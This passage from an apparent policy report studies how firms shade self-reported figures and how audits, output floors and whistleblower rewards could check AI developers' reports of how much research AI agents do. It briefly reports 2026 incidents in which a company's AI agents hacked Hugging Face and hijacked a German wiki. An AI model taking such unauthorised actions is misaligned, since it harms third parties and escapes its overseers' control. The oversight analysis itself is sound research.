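Telle interprets the difference as evasion, but it could also partly reflect skill, since an inspector who has visited many sites may notice problems that a firm's own staff overlook. The comparison shows that self-audits miss violations, but not how many of the omissions were deliberate. A regulator comparing an AI developer's own count of sabotage attempts with an outsider's count would have the same difficulty telling deliberate omissions from oversights.

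Announcing that inspections would become more frequent had no effect on compliance, although in the formula a higher p should have increased it. Telle's explanation is that the agency usually responds to a violation with a warning and punishes only firms that then fail to fix it. If a firm faces no penalty the first time it is caught, F is zero and the firm has no more reason to comply when p is 50% than when it is 10%. An AI reporting law would have the same weakness if it let developers correct false reports without penalty after an audit, because a developer would do best to wait and see whether anyone checked.

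An actual inspection, by contrast, substantially improved a firm's later compliance. This fits the same explanation, because a firm that has had a warning faces a real penalty the next time. But inspectors in Norway also teach firms about the rules and cleaner equipment, which makes compliance cheaper. If the teaching is the main reason for the improvement, an audit that helps a developer sort its compute jobs correctly could improve its next report even without a larger fine.

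### Silence and held-back effort in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unraveling argument with a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could disclose it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. In theory, the first player should disclose every number except perhaps 1.

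Players with high numbers disclosed them, but those with low numbers often kept quiet. Keeping quiet made sense because many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence. The players who kept quiet had fairly accurate beliefs about what the guessers would guess. The guessers' mistakes tended to persist unless they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been.

The earlier example of five developers, with automated shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, shows the effect such mistakes could have. If the regulator treats silence as a sign of 60% automation, the developers at 70% and 90% both stay silent, and the regulator underestimates their shares by 20 points on average. A professional regulator should do better than volunteers playing for small sums. But it would rarely find out what a silent developer had been hiding, so it might not get the feedback that improved the volunteers'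 guesses in the laboratory. Occasional audits of silent developers would provide that feedback.

In an experiment on the ratchet effect (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), volunteers played firms and workers who could not sign binding contracts for more than one period. Many able workers held back early on to hide their ability. This behaviour almost disappeared when the experimenters introduced competition for the later period, whether it favoured the workers or the firms.

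AI regulation mostly lacks that kind of competition. A developer that dislikes next year's duties cannot take its reports to a rival regulator in the same country, and the regulator cannot replace the developer with another one. The version of the experiment without competition, where the ratchet effect was strong, is therefore the closer match. The experiment supports the theory that people hide ability when it will be used against them, but the players' gains were far too small to show how much a company would hide to avoid years of extra duties.

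### A simulated regulator

A simulation could in principle study AI companies directly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of six invented AI companies, with customers, investors, news media, a regulator and a body that publishes test scores. Language models made the strategic decisions for the companies, investors and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determined them in others.

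Dave and colleagues did not test whether audits or mandatory disclosure make companies more honest, though they list both questions as studies their software could support. In their simulation, the regulator can order an audit, which is assumed to make the company's research 15% less efficient for three simulated months. The audit cannot uncover a hidden failure, so it slows a company equally whether or not the company has anything to hide.

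The main study examined tests whose questions companies cannot see in advance. When language models made the decisions, keeping all the tests private brought published scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on ten of the thirteen tests and further from it on the other three.

A smaller study let companies pay the evaluator for extra attempts at a test and for early access to new tests. In two runs with language models playing the companies, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly and the market became less concentrated. In thirty runs where the companies followed fixed rules, the market became more concentrated on average. Neither change in concentration is well established, but the difference suggests that the direction may depend on whether language models or fixed rules control the companies.

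Such a simulation can show whether an outcome follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption it depends on. Dave and colleagues use theirs to generate hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market. If someone added fines of $300 million and audits that caught 80% of false reports, the simulated companies run by fixed rules would just follow those rules. Those run by language models might respond less predictably, but their choices would be evidence about language models, not about executives.

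### From many plants to a few developers

The Gujarat result about auditors is the most likely to apply to AI. A developer that picks its own evaluator, negotiates what the evaluator may see and pays for the evaluation has the same power over the evaluator that the factories had over their auditors. AI evaluators may care more about their reputations, and Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms can have better incentives. But they add that recent American financial history shows these incentives are not enough without oversight.

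The reform would be difficult to copy exactly because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier AI developer. An auditor would also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work, though that also gives the two sides more time to become friendly. The central fund and the rechecks don't need a large pool of auditors, but the rechecks do need someone independent and competent to carry them out.

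The Danish result suggests looking for figures that outsiders already hold. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a developer rents, and its invoices could confirm much of the developer's capital share. The provider is less likely to know whether a person or an AI agent started a particular job, so the split between agents and people is more like self-reported income. Google runs its own data centres, so it has no outside supplier that could provide such figures.

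The outsider must also have no reason to help the developer. A Danish employer gains nothing by understating wages, which it deducts as a cost. Cloud companies, however, want to keep their largest customers, including AI developers, and some have invested in those developers. A regulator that asks cloud companies for data might therefore need to check a sample of it, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

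There is no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports from AI developers. The Gujarat plants each had less than about $2 million in reported capital, and a $900 audit used standard instruments to check each pollutant against a numerical limit. AI auditors have no agreed instrument for measuring how much of a project an AI agent led. A large developer also has far more to gain than a Gujarat plant from misleading auditors, and more ways to reward an accommodating one. Its response to an honest audit would depend on whether it expected the regulator to act. About 10% of the Gujarat plants that filed reports had been cut off from their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment, so the threat there was familiar.

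A regulator would learn little from an experiment on the developers themselves. If it randomly assigned new audit rules to three of six developers, there would be only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if the rules had no effect, those three would turn out to be the most honest of the six 1 time in 20.

Each developer runs a very large number of compute jobs, however, and a regulator could randomise among those. After an auditor had classified a developer's jobs as agent-run or human-run, a second team could reclassify a random sample without seeing the auditor's answers. If the two teams often disagreed, the regulator would know that the auditor was unreliable or the definition unclear. The comparison would not catch jobs missing from the logs or errors that both teams made, but it would give the regulator some evidence about q from the developers it oversees.

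## How firms in other industries have reported their own risks

Large banks are more like AI developers than taxpayers or small factories are, because they have much more at stake. Their own risk estimates help determine how much capital they must hold, and the sums run to billions. Nobody has randomised these rules, so researchers compare a bank's report with what happened afterwards, or with other banks' reports on the same loan.

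A bank's capital is the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors lost anything. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets standards that require more capital for riskier loans. Its Basel II standard, introduced in 2007, lets a bank estimate its loans' risk with its own models once a supervisor approves them. A bank that reports less risk can lend more with the same capital.

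### Default estimates at German banks

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) uses the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 used their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement could depend on its own estimates for some loans and on a fixed formula for others. The bank estimated the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year for both groups of loans.

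Two banks that lend to the same firm should make similar estimates of its default risk, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. But for the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. Banks also charged more interest on those loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9% on other loans, which suggests they knew about risks they were not reporting.

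Behn and colleagues sorted the 237,985 loans under the banks' own models into four equal groups by reported risk and compared the estimates with actual defaults.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, from the estimate | The same, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
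| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply at low levels of risk and more slowly at high ones, so a small understatement of risk saves the most capital on borrowers who look safe. The banks understated risk most for these borrowers. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk than other banks did for the same firm. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, a rise of 76%.

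Supervisors had little chance of noticing the understatement. They checked hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. The understatement was mostly in new loans. The banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, a change that would have been easy to spot. In the audit condition, p was high because the rules required a yearly check of every model, but q was low.

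Part of the gap may not be deliberate. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a firm's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%. The first offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the register records 1% even though no bank misreported its estimate. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but think the interest rates suggest that banks knew the risks were higher than they reported. An AI developer's figures could similarly understate automation if managers gave new work to agents mainly in categories that count for little on the reporting form.

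### Banks that rate the same loan differently

American regulators collect risk estimates from banks that share the same large loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates with the median for each loan, using nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's default estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

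Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates. Their estimates were up to one percentage point below those of high-capital banks, enough to change the capital that a typical loan requires by about a third. The pattern was stronger for large loans and for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, so these banks apparently used information in their pricing that they left out of their reports. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), has the same main findings.

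Banks' estimates can differ without shading. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace part of the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information. Better evidence of an incentive to shade is that a bank's estimates fell relative to other banks' when its capital ratio fell. Plosser and Santos note that the rules specified no penalty for a poor model. The penalty F would therefore be close to zero even if regulators compared every estimate with those of other banks.

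The American and German studies conflict on how understatement varies with borrowers' risk. In the German study, Behn and colleagues found the most understatement among the safest borrowers, while in the American study, Plosser and Santos found that low capital had a stronger effect on estimates for riskier ones. Both explain their result by the curvature of the same formula. Behn and colleagues argue that a small change in the estimate saves more required capital at low risk, and Plosser and Santos that a bank needs a bigger change at high risk to save the same amount. Because this explanation fits both results, it is weak support for either, but the link between low capital and low estimates does not depend on it.

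Plosser and Santos compared each bank with its peers, so they would have missed any understatement that all 15 banks shared. Yardstick comparisons in general have this weakness. The German study avoids it because it also has data on actual defaults. Plosser and Santos also warn that once regulators make formal comparisons, a bank may report what it expects the others to report.

### Trading losses

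Banks also report the risk of their trading, usually as value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Anyone who sees the daily results can count how often losses exceed this figure. If the figure is accurate, that should happen 0.63 times on average in a quarter with 63 trading days.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, which they estimate corresponds to understating the risk by about 20%. The effect more than tripled in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed accurate figures. Sizova also found underreporting in a larger hand-collected sample.

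The banks that were losing money might have had accurate models that failed in the crisis. To separate the effect of incentives from that of model quality, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the Basel rules. A bank's trading capital is its reported figure times a multiplier, which is 3 if the bank had four or fewer breaches in the past year and rises to 4 at ten breaches. A bank with five or more also has to justify its model to the supervisor. Banks that could expect to stay below the threshold averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, and those that could expect to cross it averaged 2.38. Begley and colleagues argue that the second group had less to lose from further breaches, while the quality of a model is unlikely to change abruptly at the threshold. But the second group has only 24 observations.

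The check was good at detecting understated risk, but the penalty was weak. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its risk by a fifth will have about eight breaches a year, and about a 90% chance of more than four. Suppose an honest figure would require $300 million of capital. Understating it by a fifth lowers the requirement to $240 million. Even after ten breaches, the multiplier of 4 raises the requirement to only $320 million, $20 million more than the honest figure would have required. The higher requirement also comes later, when the bank may find it easier to raise capital. A supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model in extreme cases, but a bank short of capital today may accept that risk.

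### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirements. Under this "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, cannot be less than 72.5% of what the regulator's standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. Banks can still benefit from understating their risk, but only until they reach the floor. The floor therefore limits G even if the regulator doesn't detect the understatement.

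The countries that agreed on the floor have since diverged:

- The UK published its final rules in January 2026 and plans to apply them from 1 January 2027, with a further year's delay for models of trading risk, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). Eurofi expects the British floor to reach its full level by 2030.
- The EU has the floor in its rules but has been debating whether to weaken it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, calls the case for doing so flimsy, and says that there is no evidence that capital requirements have constrained lending by euro area banks.
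- American regulators fought hard for the floor in the original negotiations, as the Risk.net article *US blows the floors off Basel III* recalls, but left it out of the rules they proposed in March 2026.

CEPS argues that the American proposal is not a precedent for removing the European floor, because the proposal also stops banks from using most of their own models for credit risk. A bank that cannot use its own default estimates cannot lower its capital requirement by understating them. But the proposal keeps models mainly for trading risk, where Begley and colleagues found that banks understated it.

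A regulator could give AI developers a similar floor. It might treat a developer's automated share as at least 72.5% of its capital share, since auditors can check the capital share against the books. A developer with a capital share of 75% would then count as at least 54% automated, and it could not escape the pause by reporting 45%. But a developer whose human researchers ran very expensive experiments would also have to pause. Banks with unusually safe loans have the same complaint about the output floor.

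### Air pollution between readings

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings taken by state and local agencies to judge whether counties meet its air quality limits. If a county fails, local factories face expensive requirements and the area can lose federal highway funding. To save money, many monitoring sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance.

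Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on all six days of the monitoring cycle. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit. The gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was none at sites that took readings daily. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to cut polluting activities on monitored days.

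Each reading may have been accurate, but the audits were too rare and, above all, too predictable, with the audit probability p equal to 1 on one day and 0 on the next five. Daily readings cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for readings every sixth day. Choosing the days at random would not have required more readings, but the EPA wanted to avoid the administrative cost. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an audit of compute logs from a week it knew about in advance, since it could schedule its agents' work around that week.

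Local agencies can also skip readings. The EPA usually lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter and ignores the missing days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether 1,359 monitors stopped working more often on days when the local government had forecast bad air. It found suspicious clusters of monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City was a third less likely to take a reading on such days.

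EPA officials suggested that agencies might be doing maintenance before the pollution arrived, but Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would still make the monitors miss the peaks. They propose filling the gaps with estimates from nearby monitors, which would reduce the reward for switching one off. This works only where other monitors are close enough, and Mu and colleagues could fill just 39% of the missing values for fine particles. Models of strategic ignorance describe the same failure, in which a missing figure harms the agent less than a bad one.

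### Toxic releases

American factories also report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law does not generally require them to take new measurements, so many of the figures are estimates. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that when factories reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops.

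They also looked at the first digits of the monitors' readings and the factories' reports. In many collections of naturally varying numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. If the readings fit the pattern and the reports do not, the reports are suspect. But the test would miss a factory that understated everything by the same proportion, because multiplying every number by a constant doesn't change the pattern. Understating everything by the same proportion would also be a natural way for an AI developer to shade its report.

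Some of the errors went against the factories' interests. A review in the archive of NACWA, an association of American wastewater utilities, found that factories had reported acids as "released" when they should have reported zero, because they had used up the acids in treating their wastewater. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* that reporting for lead got better over time, which they call a puzzle. The inventory's main weakness was a low q, because an air monitor picks up pollution from many sources and can rarely show that one factory's figure is false.

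### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars could pass the laboratory emissions test required for sale in the United States while exceeding the legal limit on the road. In the spring of 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They reported in May 2014 that two Volkswagen models had emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit.

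California's air regulator and the EPA pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016, the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

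The company faced a large F while it was cheating, because the law allowed fines of up to $37,500 a car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. The official test was certain to take place, so p was 1. But q was close to zero, and neither a certain test nor a huge fine deters cheating if the test cannot detect it. The road test worked because the software could not recognise it as a test. An auditor of research automation would similarly learn more from watching ordinary work without notice than from a demonstration the developer had prepared.

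### Reports that were close to the truth

For the German loans whose capital requirements came from the fixed formula, the same banks' own default estimates closely matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in the following years. Understating these estimates would not have reduced the banks' capital requirements. The banks also had a reason to make them accurate, because a supervisor would approve a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. A regulator could give AI developers a similar trial period, in which reported figures trigger no duties, to learn what honest reports look like. It could expect the figures to become less accurate once duties began.

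Trading risk is a better example, because the report had consequences. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample had only 0.09 breaches a quarter, about a seventh of the expected number, so they were overstating their risk, perhaps partly to stay below the penalty threshold. Every figure could be checked against daily results without an auditor, and capital was relatively easy to raise, so G was small. In 2007 to 2009, the rate rose to 1.52 breaches a quarter. Market turmoil explains some of the increase, but the banks whose capital had fallen most had the most breaches. A penalty that keeps reports honest in calm years may therefore be too small when a firm is desperate, and an AI developer may have the most to gain from shading its reports in a close race with a competitor.

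### Shading that nobody measured

Each of these studies needed a second measurement, such as later defaults, trading losses, satellite images or a drive on the road. The German estimates were wrong for five years in a row, and it took the central bank's complete loan register to show it. Shading cannot be detected without a second measurement, so an industry that lacks one may look more honest than banking only for that reason. The studies therefore cannot show what share of firms report truthfully, or how often an AI developer would shade its report. No later event, comparable to a loan default, reveals what share of last year's research was done by AI agents.

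The results mostly agree with the experiments. Danish taxpayers hid income mainly where no employer also reported it, and banks understated risk most on loans to private companies, about which outsiders had little information. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories they inspected reported readings just inside the legal limit. Similarly, American counties had cleaner air on the days when it was officially monitored.

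Norwegian firms complied better after an inspection, while banks that had already used up their permitted breaches went on to have more. The penalties may explain the difference. A Norwegian firm usually received a warning first and faced a real penalty only for the next violation. For a bank, the largest penalty came from crossing the threshold, and the multiplier stopped rising after the tenth breach. The banks' breaches may also have continued because their models remained bad. If the penalties are the explanation, a reporting law for AI developers should penalize a second false report more heavily than the first.

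## Whistleblower rewards as a check on reports

The researchers who caught banks, factories and a carmaker distorting their reports all needed a second measurement. Some employees at an AI developer already have one, because they run the compute clusters, sort jobs into categories or see the figures that managers use for budgets. If one of them becomes a whistleblower, meaning someone who reveals an employer's wrongdoing, the regulator has a reason to audit that developer, which raises p in the audit condition. The regulator's auditors also know which records to open, which raises q.

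In the running example, a developer gains $60 million by understating its figure and loses $300 million if the regulator catches it. Suppose the developer does this by filing its agents' jobs under "experiments", and an ordinary audit discovers the misfiling only 20% of the time. The regulator would have to audit every low report to deter this. If it audits one in ten, the developer expects to lose only $6 million.

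If there is also a 20% chance that an insider tips off the regulator, which then always audits and finds the shading 95% of the time, the developer's expected loss becomes 0.2 × $285 million + 0.8 × $6 million = $61.8 million. The developer then does better to report honestly, even though the regulator does no more routine audits than before.

The chance of a tip depends on how many people know that a reported figure is false. If 20 people know and each has a 1.1% chance of reporting it, the regulator has about a 20% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If only five know, each must have a 4.4% chance of reporting it for the regulator's chance to stay the same. A developer can therefore make a tip less likely by telling fewer people, and this gets easier as automation rises because AI agents can reclassify the jobs in place of employees.

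### How large a reward should be

An employee who reports an employer can lose the job, unvested shares and the chance of working elsewhere in a small industry. Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016) models both such losses and the risk that a reward will attract false reports. In the model, the best reward doesn't always rise as either increases.

Suppose an employee expects to lose $2 million by reporting and thinks the regulator has an even chance of proving the case. They would need a reward of at least $4 million, or less if conscience also motivates them. If the expected loss were $4 million, the regulator should probably offer $8 million. If it were $50 million, the reward would have to be $100 million, which would also tempt people with a grudge and a plausible story. The regulator might then do better with a modest reward aimed at employees who have less to lose.

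The risk of false reports has a similar effect. Suppose false tips lead the regulator to penalise an honest developer 5% of the time. An honest developer then pays $15 million in penalties on average, so the regulator has to catch a developer that shades its report 25% of the time instead of 20%. A larger reward could bring in the extra true tips. *Of snitches and riches* (2018), Givati's later article on tax and securities rewards, argues that a greater chance of successful false reports may require a larger reward, and criticises the two agencies' rules for ignoring this. But if every increase brings in as many successful false tips as true ones, raising the reward doesn't help. Givati's theory favours rewards over hiring more investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

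Money is only one motive for whistleblowing. Heyes and Kapur's *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (2009) compares several psychological theories of why employees report and finds that the best policy depends on which theory is right. An engineer who acts from conscience might keep quiet if the penalty would close the company and put colleagues out of work, while an angry one might welcome a ruinous penalty and be careless with the facts. In general, their best policy neither sets the largest possible penalty nor routinely pursues every complaint, even when pursuing complaints is free. This is a reason not to rely on enormous fines and almost no audits, even though that would be cheap.

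Very heavy punishment can also make reports less informative when accusers have no proof. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), potential accusers become more willing to speak when they expect others to speak too. Their reports can then depend so much on these expectations that they reveal almost nothing about the crime. One remedy is a smaller punishment.

### Why a regulator should ignore some tips

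A developer may be unable to stop its employees from talking to regulators, but it can threaten to punish them afterwards. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model a regulator that relies on an insider whose employer can retaliate if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator intervenes after every tip and never otherwise, the employer knows that any intervention means somebody has talked. It can then stop the tips by threatening to retaliate whenever the regulator intervenes.

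Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has sent a tip about a given developer. The table shows what the developer can infer when auditors arrive.

| Audit rate after a tip | Audit rate without a tip | Chance that an audit follows a tip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 33% | 25% |

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an earlier version of the work, gives a simple rule for setting these rates. The regulator should first get people to complain, then increase enforcement without making an intervention a stronger sign that someone complained. It could start with the rates in the second row, even though they mean ignoring most tips, and move to the third row once employees had begun to come forward.

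In the third row, the regulator must audit one in three low reports that nobody has complained about. These audits catch some shading without a tip. With q at 0.2, they cost a shading developer $20 million on average, so a 15% chance of a tip is enough to deter shading.

This conflicts with the public draw that would prove the regulator was keeping its promise to audit. If auditors visited a developer that had not been drawn, its managers would know that someone had tipped off the regulator. An independent office could instead run the draw in private, give developers with tips against them a higher chance of selection, and publish only the yearly number of audits. Developers could still check that audits were happening, though not that the draw was fair.

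### Evidence from fraud cases

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines every reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played important parts in detecting these frauds, and detection did not rely mainly on investors, auditors or the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Differences in access to information and in monetary and reputational incentives help explain who came forward. The sample includes only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing.

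Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, an average of about $2.4 million each. These figures show that the programme attracts useful information, but they don't measure deterrence, because a fraud that a company decides not to commit produces no tip.

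The most common objection is that rewards attract false tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The other 15,000 still amount to about 300 for each award made that year, although many of the tips that earned no award may have been honest mistakes or about small violations. The SEC also barred five people who had repeatedly filed baseless claims for awards. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino observe in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes. In their model, rewards should be larger where retaliation is severe, and penalties for lying should rise with rewards. They warn that such programmes don't work where courts are imprecise.

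An AI regulator would receive far fewer tips, but each would be harder to assess. If an audit costs $4 million and catching a shaded report is worth $50 million, as before, and audits succeed 95% of the time after a true tip, an audit is worthwhile when more than about one tip in 12 is true. False tips are therefore a smaller problem for the regulator's budget than for the honest developers that have to host the auditors.

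A reward set as a percentage of the fine also gives an employee a reason to wait. If each false quarterly report brings a $20 million fine, a 30% reward is worth $6 million after one report and $24 million after four. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, so some people do wait too long. The SEC pays only for original information, so an employee who waits risks losing the reward to a colleague who reports first, but that risk is small if only two or three people know. A fixed reward would remove the incentive to wait.

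Rewards may also draw complaints away from the company's own compliance staff, who could correct a wrong figure before it reaches the regulator. In Iwasaki's model, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), small outside rewards instead increase internal reporting, because managers take an internal complaint more seriously when the employee could go to the government next. Iwasaki (2025) concludes that as rewards grow, internal reporting peaks and then falls to zero because employees go straight to the agency.

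The SEC can raise an award for someone who reported internally first. It reduced no awards in fiscal 2025 for interfering with a company's internal reporting system, but this is weak evidence on whether rewards lead employees to bypass those systems, since an employee who ignores a system hasn't interfered with it. An AI law could let an employee complain internally and treat the date of that complaint as the date of the tip, so that nobody would lose a reward by giving the company a chance to correct its figure.

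### Whether a capped fine can pay for tips

The SEC's reward formula works badly with small fines because it applies only when sanctions exceed $1 million. If a law caps the fine for a false report at $1 million, a case over a single false report can never earn a reward. A case covering several false reports could exceed the threshold if the cap applied to each report separately.

| Sanctions collected | Smallest reward (10%) | Largest reward (30%) |
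|---|---|---|
| $1 million, for one report | None | None |
| $4 million, for four reports | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| $40 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| $240 million | $24 million | $72 million |

The employee who needed $4 million would not report in either of the first two cases. The developer's total loss from exposure may be $300 million, but that does not increase the reward, because a percentage reward applies only to money that the government collects. A pause or the loss of customers hurts the developer but produces no money to share with the whistleblower. One whistleblower who substantially advanced an SEC investigation had received no payment by the end of fiscal 2025 because the agency had not collected any money.

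The reward also depends on how many cases the agency chooses to bring. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and monetary relief to about $1.1 billion. An employee deciding whether to risk a career has to guess whether the agency will follow up, and a falling number of cases makes that seem less likely.

A legislature could avoid these problems by paying a fixed sum from public funds, for example $5 million for a tip that leads auditors to a materially false figure. If the offer deterred developers from shading their reports, the government would seldom have to pay. If it paid once a year, the annual cost would be close to that of a single audit.

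### What AI employees stand to lose

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The average SEC award in fiscal 2026 would have covered that loss, but only for someone sure of winning one. Shares also discourage tips because the news can lower their value. An employee with $10 million in shares loses $1 million if the share price falls by a tenth, even if nobody discovers who sent the tip.

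In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Speaking up is even harder on small teams, because a manager can often work out who knew a particular figure.

A tip's usefulness also depends on what the employee can prove. "AI now leads most of our research" is an opinion that another employee could honestly dispute. A message telling staff to file agents' jobs under "experiments" is much better evidence, and it also shows what the managers knew. Insiders who can provide such evidence are particularly valuable when the law punishes only deliberate lies, because it is hard to contradict a developer that claims never to have measured how much of its research AI does using its compute logs alone.

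In 2026, several AI employees went public with safety concerns, though none of the cases below involved a tip that a reported automation figure was false. Safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Such public warnings show regulators that insiders are worried, but they don't give auditors a record to check.

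The most disputed case is OpenAI's firing of the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing it with an outside safety organisation. The researchers deny going beyond their jobs. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of whistleblowers, Balesni says the company objected to the amount of contact with outside safety groups.

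The public does not know what the three shared, if anything, so we cannot tell from this case whether OpenAI punished whistleblowing or enforced an ordinary security rule. Employees at any developer may still hesitate to speak frankly to an outside evaluator. If private evaluators audit automation reports, that hesitation lowers q even when nobody intends to deceive them.

Nolan also reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and that the public learned of it only from independent researchers. Some employees presumably knew too. By contrast, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Employees may speak more readily when they can do so in large numbers and without revealing company secrets, neither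 of which is possible when reporting a false figure.

### Laws that protect and laws that pay

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose serious risks. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, say that it covers safety disclosures only if they concern a "catastrophic" risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who knew only that a developer had reported 45% instead of 65% would struggle to show such a risk. But filing a false report may be illegal, and many state whistleblower laws cover reports of legal violations. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, as saying that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press.

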